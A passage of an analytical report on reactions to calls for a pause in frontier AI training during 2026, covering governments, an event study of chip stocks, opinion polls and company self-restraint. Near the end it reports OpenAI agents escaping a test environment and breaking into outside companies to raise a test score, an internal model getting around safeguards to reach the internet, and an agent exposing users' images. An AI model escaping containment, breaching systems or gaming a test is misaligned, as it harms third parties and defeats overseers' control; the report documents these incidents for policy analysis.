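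Another explanation is that Beijing would negotiate limits if Washington treated it as an equal. Even in its angry statement of 9 September, the commerce ministry offered talks based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". After the September summit, Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre, wrote that the presidents wanted relations to rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity. China also has its own reasons to want limits on American models. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials fear someone could use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon against their country. But nobody has yet made Beijing an offer on equal terms, so nobody knows whether it would accept one.

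China may also simply gain when others slow down. State media's criticism of Amodei is weak evidence against this, because they were reacting to a slowdown that came with tighter controls, which would cancel much of the gain. A slowdown would also leave Chinese developers with less American work to learn from, as in Gan's model. A government hoping to profit quietly might attack the controls and say as little as possible about speed, but a government that wanted a fair deal could easily do the same.

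The September agreements do not show which of the three explanations is right, because Beijing would want a dialogue and a hotline under all of them. Choices that required China to give something up would be more informative.

| Event | If Beijing has little fear of AI | If it wants equal terms | If it wants others to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington offers more chips in return for a verified limit on training in both countries | Wants the chips, calls the limit unnecessary | Bargains over details and accepts inspectors | Accepts the limit in principle, resists inspectors |
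| A leading American company pauses alone, with no new controls on China | Shows little interest | Proposes a matching step | Praises the pause and lets Chinese companies continue |
| A Chinese model escapes its developer's control | Treats it as an ordinary fault | Warns Washington and expects the same in return | Hides it and carries on |

Offering chips would reveal the most about what Beijing wants, but Washington could not take them back if Beijing broke the bargain. A less risky test would be whether the two sides manage to define an AI incident, and whether China ever reports one of its own. Even then the answer may be mixed, because a security official worried about Mythos and a commerce official worried about chip supplies could want different things from the same talks.

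### Other governments

Britain's clearest response came on 30 November, 79 days after the essay. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far the compact is only a proposal, and its four subjects do not include a limit on training. The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding.

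Burnham could act sooner at home, where a parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In Ruby's story, five governments ask within 48 hours for binding rules, whereas the real proposal came from one government, which took eleven weeks and asked for less.

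European Union leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI on 13 November in Dublin, and most of what came out of it favoured faster development. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, described plans for seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion. Governments that are trying to catch up have little reason to ask for a pause that would leave them behind. The EU has unusually strong powers over finished models, because the AI Act lets the Commission restrict a dangerous general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market. An American developer would then lose sales in Europe but could continue training models at home.

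China wants the United Nations to lead, and the Security Council is the UN body that can bind every member state. The United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so a binding pause through the Council would need both to agree. The Council debated AI in July 2023 and September 2025 without adopting a resolution, and in the second debate the American delegate rejected international control of the technology.

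South Korea, whose president chaired the debate in 2025, has more influence than most middle powers. Its companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, so it could help enforce a pause but would also lose exports during one. Its AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. The law is binding, but it predates the calls to slow down and does not limit how large a model may be.

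| Date | Who | Response | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | Risk duties for the largest models, already in place | Binding rule, but not on speed |
| 14–15 September | China | Two replies by the foreign ministry | Statement |
| By 21 September | US and China | First AI dialogue | Meeting |
| 26 September | US and China | Agreement to create an incident channel | Voluntary commitment |
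| 13 November | EU | Leaders' discussion in Dublin | Meeting |
| 30 November | UK | Proposal for a Manchester Compact | Statement |
| July 2023 and September 2025 | UN Security Council | Earlier debates on AI, no resolution | Meeting |

### What governments could promise

Suppose that Washington and Beijing did agree to a limit, and that they borrowed South Korea's figure and banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The time that 20,000 of them would need to reach the limit is

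10²⁶ / (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

A company that normally uses 200,000 such chips to serve customers could therefore break the agreement in five months by diverting one chip in ten. Satellite images of the building would look the same, its electricity use would hardly change, and inspectors who counted the chips would find none missing. If a Chinese company rented the chips in Malaysia, inspectors in China would find nothing, so a treaty would also need to include the countries that host data centres.

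To catch this, inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, which would require access to records or monitoring devices inside buildings full of trade secrets. The United States accuses Chinese companies of copying its models, and the account linked to China's state broadcaster accuses Claude of covert monitoring. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors in soon, and neither can sensibly assure its public that the other has stopped.

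A higher limit would be easier to check. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, reaching it with the same 20,000 diverted chips would take about four years. Anyone who wanted to cheat faster would have to divert most of the data centre's capacity, and its customers would notice. Governments could credibly agree to cap the very largest runs well before they could agree to stop training altogether. The incident channel requires even less, since neither side has to admit an inspector, but a government could break its promise by hiding an accident without anyone knowing.

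## How investors reacted

Investors could respond to Amodei's essay within two days, whereas Britain took eleven weeks. The essay came out on a Saturday, and the New York stock market next opened on Monday 14 September. That day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

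Chip makers did much worse. Nvidia closed down 3.36%, losing $176.6 billion in market value and ending the day worth $5.08 trillion (郑, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, 2026). Memory chip makers fell further. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had its worst day since 1 July (财经网, *美股半导体股全线大跌，康宁重挫13%，英特尔、美光科技、SK海力士跌超5%*, 2026).

Some published figures are from the middle of the day. The early figures below are from the opening bell or from 11:26 am, when Roytburg (2026) described the market in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Several of the closing figures are from TMTPost's *美股收评* (2026).

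| | Early trading | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.20% (open) | −0.56% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% (11:26) | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | −3.33% (open) | −3.36% |
| Micron (memory) | −6.69% (open) | −5.25% |
| SK Hynix (memory) | −7.29% (open) | more than −7% |
| Amazon | about −1.6% (11:26) | −1.26% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% (11:26) | +1.97% |
| Meta | about +1.4% (11:26) | +2.71% |
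| Alphabet | almost +2% (11:26) | +3.22% |

Cybersecurity companies gained the most. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose 12 to 14%, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). After Amodei's warning about AI agents, investors apparently expected companies to spend more on cybersecurity.

### Why Nvidia fell and Alphabet rose

Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' capital spending on data centres and the chips inside them, much of it by Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it had.

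Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a cloud company takes in $150 billion a year from its operations and spends $130 billion of it on data centres, leaving $20 billion. If it cuts that spending by $40 billion and its customers stay, it has $60 billion left, but its suppliers lose $40 billion in sales.

Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. That would also explain why Meta's shares rose. But companies catching up need chips, so Luria's account better explains why chip makers' shares fell. Neither account explains how Amazon's shares moved. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, which a slowdown might make less valuable, but Alphabet also owns a stake, and its shares rose the most among the large technology companies.

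### Estimating the effect on Nvidia

Nvidia might have fallen that Monday even if Amodei had written nothing. Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a piece of news from the general movement of the market. They first work out the return they would have expected from a share, given what the market did, and subtract it from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return:

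abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

Beta is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 1.8 typically falls 1.8% when the market falls 1%. Researchers estimate beta from past daily returns, leaving out the days around the event. For Nvidia, 1.8 is a plausible assumption. Kearing (2026), in *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Down 3.4%*, gives the share price as $218.29 before the weekend and $210.96 on Monday, a fall of 3.36%. With the S&P 500 as the market,

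expected return = 1.8 × (−0.48%) = −0.86%

abnormal return = −3.36% − (−0.86%) = −2.50%

Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion before trading began, so the 2.5% abnormal loss came to about $131 billion. This estimate changes only modestly with the choice of beta, from $151 billion at a beta of 1 to $114 billion at a beta of 2.5.

The calculation assumes that the essay played no part in the market's fall, which is doubtful. Nvidia makes up roughly 8% of the S&P 500, so its fall alone took about 0.27 percentage points off the index. If the market would have been flat without the essay, the whole $177 billion was abnormal.

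A loss of this size is also hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. If Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, an abnormal fall of 2.5% or more happens on about one day in ten. On 27 August, Nvidia had risen 8.74% after forecasting that its revenue would grow by about 70% in its 2028 financial year. That added $441.5 billion to its value, more than three times the abnormal loss on 14 September. The chip index is better evidence because price moves specific to individual companies partly cancel out. Even if chip shares usually move twice as much as the market, the market's move accounts for less than one percentage point of the index's 5.86% fall.

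### Oil, bonds and interest rates

An event study works best on a day with little other news, but 14 September also brought news about oil and interest rates. Saudi Arabia had shut down an important pipeline, and Brent crude closed at $105.68 a barrel after rising above $108 in the morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5% for the first time in almost three years. Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday at 88%. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, which especially hurts fast-growing technology companies.

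These other causes probably account for much of the fall in the indexes. On Tuesday the S&P 500 fell 0.52% and the Nasdaq 0.84%, both slightly more than on Monday. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed Tuesday's decline to the expected rate rise.

Expensive oil and higher interest rates do not explain the split between companies nearly as well. They should have hurt Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft too, but those three rose by an average of 2.6%, about six percentage points better than Nvidia. There is also no obvious reason why an oil shock would produce a record daily gain in a cybersecurity fund. The pattern of gains and losses is therefore stronger evidence that investors were reacting to the essay than the size of the fall in any index is.

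### The recovery

The indexes soon recovered. By Friday 18 September the Nasdaq was up 0.72% on the week and the S&P 500 was down only 0.08%, TMTPost reported. The following Tuesday the Nasdaq closed at a record and the chip index had its highest close since mid-July, according to 每经网's *美股三大指数收盘涨跌不一* (2026). Micron rose 5% that day. By the close on 13 October, the S&P 500 was 1.9% above its level before the essay and the Nasdaq was 3.3% above, based on closing prices in 정's *뉴욕증시 3대 지수 일제히 하락...반도체주 약세 이어져* (2026).

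Investors may have decided that no slowdown was coming. Trump had dismissed the idea by then, and no company had named a training run it would delay. But prices might have risen even more without the essay, and an event study can't show whether this happened because random price movements accumulate over time. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation over 20 trading days is about 2% × √20, or 9%, which would hide a lasting loss of 2.5%. Company news also affects share prices. Nvidia rose on 28 September, when most technology shares fell, after it raised its limit on share buybacks by $150 billion.

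In November, Nvidia's shares fell much further for reasons that had little to do with a pause. The five days to 11 November were their worst since 2022. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) lists a board investigation into Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation. Huang then resigned, and the shares opened as much as 14% lower, according to PBS News' *Sharp swings for Nvidia and oil prices weigh on Wall Street* (2026). Any measure of how investors reacted to Anthropic's training delay that month would have to exclude the effects of these events.

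### OpenAI waits and Anthropic lists

Altman said that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13% on Monday, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The postponement may have contributed as much to the fall as the slowdown did, because a listing would have made SoftBank's stake easier to value and sell.

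Anthropic kept to its plan for an autumn listing. It sold shares at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. According to Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed around $97, about 17% above the offer price. The S&P 500 fell 2.02% that day, four times as much as on 14 September.

Calling for a slowdown did not stop Anthropic from raising money, but in Ruby's story an actual halt puts the company's planned share sale on hold. The first-day gain is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, since it shows only that the company and its banks had set the price below what buyers would pay. Those who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close. The gain also doesn't show what Anthropic would have been worth if Amodei had never proposed slowing down.

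### Ruby's forecast

Ruby's fictional news report gives share prices for the two days after Anthropic stops training. The real figures are for one day.

| | Story, after a halt | 14 September, after a call |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −8.3% | −3.36% |
| Amazon | −4.7% | −1.26% |
| Microsoft | −4.2% | +1.97% |
| Alphabet | −3.9% | +3.22% |

Ruby correctly predicted that Nvidia would fall the most of the four, but did not foresee that some of Nvidia's biggest customers would gain. In reality, Nvidia lost 8.32% over the five trading days ending on 14 September, almost exactly the fictional figure. The match is a coincidence, since about five percentage points of the fall came before Amodei published his essay.

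The story could still be right about a halt. If Anthropic stopped training, Amazon and Alphabet would lose money on their stakes in it and might sell it less computing power, and these losses could exceed what they saved on construction. The effect on Nvidia is less obvious. If only one company stopped, its rivals would want to rent the spare chips, and total demand might hardly change. A fall of 8.3% makes sense only if investors expect the pause to spread, or conclude from it that AI will be less profitable than they had thought.

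### From a call to a halt

Luria doubted that the slowdown was real because the companies had not announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. A call can still move prices by making a halt more likely. The effect is roughly

fall in price = rise in the probability of a halt × loss if it happens

If a halt by the whole industry would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, an abnormal fall of 2.5% means that investors raised their estimate of the chance of a halt by about 8 percentage points. If a halt would cut the value by only 10%, they raised it by 25 points. The price alone isn't enough to tell which is right. In either case, most of the loss would come when companies stopped. In the 30% case, if investors had put the chance at 10% beforehand, the announcement of a halt would take away most of the remaining 27 points of value.

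The length of the pause matters too. Suppose that Nvidia's profits stopped completely for six months, then resumed as if nothing had happened. Every future profit would arrive half a year late. If investors discount the future at 10% a year, the company would be worth

1 − 1/1.1^0.5 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7%, less.

Even that is too pessimistic for a pause in training, since customers would still need chips to run existing models. A halt with no end date would cost investors far more, because it would threaten the growth they have already paid for. UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri did not expect a fundamental slowdown, but told clients after the essay that the market's expectations could already be met only in a very positive scenario for data-centre construction.

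Debt makes even a short pause more dangerous for data centre owners. Suppose a hypothetical data centre cost $10 billion, of which its owner borrowed $8 billion at 8% interest. It collects $1.5 billion a year in rent and costs $0.3 billion to run, which leaves $1.2 billion to cover $0.64 billion of interest. If AI companies cut back and the rent falls by 40%, only $0.6 billion is left, which is too little to pay the interest, let alone repay the loan. An owner without debt would earn less but could wait for demand to return. This is one reason to expect a pause to hurt Microsoft less than neoclouds, which are smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them.

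Long leases limit how much the big companies could save. A cloud company that has signed a 15-year lease on a data centre at $1 billion a year owes the rent whether or not anyone is training a model there. It can cancel future projects, as Luria expects, but not rent it has already agreed to pay. If it got out of the lease, the loss would pass to the landlord and then to the landlord's lenders. Most of these contracts might survive a six-month pause, but an indefinite one would give everyone a reason to renegotiate.

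Many shareholders have borrowed as well. 财经网 reported that investors in American shares owed their brokers more than $1.5 trillion, up 77% in 14 months. If someone buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money and the price falls 30%, the shares are worth $70 and her own stake is $20, or 29% of their value. Many brokers require a stake of at least 30%, and would ask her for cash or sell her shares. Forced sales would push prices down further, and would also lower the share prices of companies unrelated to AI if those shares were the easiest to sell.

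## How the public reacted

Public opinion barely changed after Amodei's essay, although share prices moved on the first trading day. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The pollsters questioned 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after the essay and just before the White House Accord. Of these adults, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

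Most Americans had thought for months that AI was advancing too quickly. In February, 63% said so, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A January poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* and a May poll by YouGov (2026) had similar results.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
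|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, registered voters | January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | not reported | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The polls' questions differed. Fox asked about the use of AI, for example, and 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. A rise from 63% to 64% could also be sampling error. If two polls each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

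Comparing answers to the same pollster is safer. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The employees' petition, the attack on Hugging Face and the company leaders' call for a slowdown all came between the two polls. A question about daily life may not measure fear of a catastrophe, though, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People may also have discounted the leaders' warnings, since 74% had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

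### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely seen warning came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who resigned on Tuesday 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press told him in private that they were afraid. Two other Anthropic researchers spoke out the same night, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

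By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so the number of people who read it will be much lower. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had been giving much the same warning for years without attracting this much attention.

Some critics suspected that the warning was part of a coordinated campaign, according to AInauten's *Jacob Coxon's Anthropic Resignation Sparks AI Controversy Hits 133 Million Views*, a short news summary that does not name them or offer evidence. Coxon had already written in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Anthropic's shares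 began trading in November, about when his would have vested.

Like the cost of the pause in Ruby's story, the equity Coxon gave up is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. It also doesn't show whether he told colleagues beforehand. They could have agreed to post on the same evening and still have believed every word, as the employees who organised the July petition presumably did. Sacks's accusation four days later was about OpenAI and Anthropic, not Coxon. According to Berkowitz, he suggested that the companies' call for a slowdown might be "an election-season psyop".

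### Support depends on the alternative

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting developers to stop. On 10 and 11 June, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters two questions about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved them safe (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

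Support for the same ban differed by 42 points between the two questions. Roughly two in five of these voters thought a ban was better than nothing but worse than standards. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, which does not account for any difference between people who volunteer for online panels, as these voters had, and everyone else. But that problem affects both questions, so it can hardly explain such a large gap.

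Other polls fit this pattern. From 30 July to 4 August 2025, the survey company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a "temporary pause" on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Its report, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, found 67% in favour and 16% against, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Respondents could say they were unsure but could not choose a milder policy. When Quinnipiac offered four speeds for AI development in September 2026, far fewer people wanted it to stop.

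| What people could choose | Poll | Share who chose to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Favour or oppose a temporary pause | Verasight | 67% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63% |
| Four options for the pace of development | Quinnipiac | 30%, with another 47% for slowing down |
| A temporary ban or mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute | 21% |

CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, September 2026). Campaigners for a pause and their opponents can therefore both cite accurate figures, because two-thirds of Americans support a pause but only a fifth prefer one to safety standards. The Accord was voluntary, but voters in the June survey favoured required government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

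Even the word "ban" may affect how people answer. In the same June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. That would amount to a pause if no company could show this. But the statement mentioned no alternative, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them.

It is harder to tell whether people care that a pause is temporary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. That is close to Verasight's result, although only Verasight's question used the word "temporary". But both questions included a condition for ending the pause, so neither shows what people think of a permanent one.

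### If China carried on

None of these polls asked about the same pause with and without China. The nearest comparison is between two September polls. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in Politico's poll, Americans were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Some of the difference between the polls must come from the policies they asked about, since standards sound milder than a slowdown.

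In April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, suggests that mentioning China can change some minds. At first 19% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After the pollsters raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% did, which was still a minority. Some respondents may have changed their answers only because the pollsters prompted them.

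Many Americans would also understand "falling behind" differently from the people who write about pauses. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36% thought China was already more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% weren't sure. American developers are some months ahead, and a pause would reduce that lead, but someone who thinks China is ahead may see a pause as giving up on catching up.

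A pause that included China would remove that objection if people believed China would comply. In the New Majority survey, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. To measure the effect properly, a pollster could ask 1,000 randomly chosen people about a pause that China joins and another 1,000 about the same pause without China. The margin of error on the difference would be at most

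1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points,

which is precise enough to detect a shift as large as the one in the New Majority survey.

### Votes and protests

Voters who think AI is moving too fast may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, and they may have trouble finding one who wants a slowdown. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24% said she would have done about the same on AI regulation, the highest share giving that answer on any issue in the survey.

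Seven weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, Berkowitz wrote that legislators had suddenly realised they could score political points by cracking down on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that data centres featured prominently in major races. But voters who oppose data centres may be worried about their electricity bills. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% said their biggest concern was higher electricity costs, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses.

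The midterms are therefore weak evidence of demand for a pause. The results don't show which issue decided people's votes, and even a candidate who won by opposing data centres would have no mandate to stop training. It would be more informative to ask people to name the issue that mattered most to their vote, which is different from asking whether AI is moving too fast.

A small minority of voters could still decide a close race. Suppose 64% of voters think AI is moving too fast and 3% of those would switch to a rival candidate who promised a slowdown. That is 0.64 × 0.03, or 1.9% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would change by 3.8 points. Voters who feared losing work in a pause could cancel this out by switching the other way.

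Few people have protested in the street. Before a march to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 11 July, an organiser expected about 110 people to take part. The marchers planned to ask each company's leader to promise to pause if the others did. More than ten times that number of AI company employees signed that month's petition, though signing takes less effort. In October, a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) showed a small group supporting restrictions outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

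### Who would object once a pause began

There has never been an industry-wide pause, so most predictions about objections to one are conjecture. There is some evidence about users, because four consumers have already sued over the companies' alleged agreement to slow down. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, most commonly for searching and for work. A training pause would deny these users only improvements they had never tried, unlike a pandemic lockdown, which took away things people were used to. Widespread anger therefore seems unlikely in the first few months. Companies that had planned their business around better models would probably complain sooner.

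Patients could be more effective opponents. Most Americans surveyed by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) saw promise in AI for medicine. Patients have organised against delay before. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists protested at the US Food and Drug Administration's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The activists could name the drugs they wanted, whereas patients during an AI pause would be waiting for treatments nobody had discovered, and researchers could keep using existing models. Patients would have a stronger case if a company said its next model was likely to help with a particular disease.

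Construction workers, and towns that expect tax revenue from data centres, have the most immediate reason to object to a pause, because they could lose contracts and revenue if cloud companies stopped building, as Luria thought they might. But some of their neighbours would be relieved. In the Politico poll, 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose one, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bills and to 12% if it added $50. Pollsters have not measured how a town would react to losing a data centre it was counting on.

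Other workers might welcome a pause. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. A pause in training frontier models would not necessarily stop those trucks, which often rely on more specialised AI. If drivers kept losing work during a pause, they might decide that it addressed the wrong risk.

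## When a company held back on its own

Anthropic once promised more than the conditional pause that July's marchers wanted. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to stop training stronger models whenever it could not provide the safeguards they needed. Except in an extreme emergency, this commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

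Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, mainly because it feared that less careful developers would set the pace. Its new policy still requires a delay if it cannot argue strongly that its models are safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges both the argument and the lead. The requirement therefore applies when the company would lose least by waiting, but not in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

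On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to the February revision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The latter group presumably thought Anthropic was hypocritical and did not want it to stop, so the signatures are poor evidence of support for a pause.

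Anthropic and OpenAI did hold back some of their work in 2026, although no law required it.

### Nine weeks without Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Axios reported that the model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Everyone else had to wait until 9 June for a model of the same class, when the company released Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It launched Mythos 5 at the same time, so Anthropic had restricted access to one model while it continued to develop others.

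Outsiders could check some of the evidence. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed what was public. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them.

The selected organisations gained a head start on their defences. Rivals had no reason to stop training, and by August OpenAI was also testing a model with alarming hacking abilities. The White House responded most strongly. Axios describes it as jolted into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. In that role, it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because officials were worried about the two models' safeguards, so the April announcement was not the direct cause. But the government's first binding restrictions fell on the company that had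 publicised a dangerous capability, and other companies would notice that when deciding whether to do the same.

### OpenAI halts work on Astra

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

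Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level of danger in its safety policy, in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model reaches this level if it can either break into many well-defended systems through unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and asked government agencies and safety groups to help test the model. It also delayed the wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

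OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on Astra models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In this late stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. The company also put its future training plans on hold while it improved its safety procedures, and set no date for resuming them. Its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal." Some accounts made the halt sound larger than it was. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in "frontier training efforts", and Harrison Dupré's article called the halt indefinite.

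*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI's statement of 18 August, gives the break-in at Hugging Face and the early tests of Astra as the two reasons for the pause. That is far more explanation than Ruby's fictional Anthropic gives, and it resembles the start of Kwa's imagined sequence, in which a company sees its safety arguments fail and brings in outside reviewers. But Kwa's Anthropic then asks Congress to make everyone stop, whereas OpenAI had Astra on sale by 11 September, five weeks after announcing the pause. Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

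After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches of their own, but neither appears to have stopped training in response. On 11 September Siddiqui reported that Altman had told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. The next day, Amodei published his first essay on pacing.

OpenAI halted training again that month. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the trigger was an internal model that got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. It describes a series of incidents, including one in which an agent used a public chatbot service and exposed users' images. The controls OpenAI had tightened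 in August were evidently not enough.

### Anthropic's six weeks

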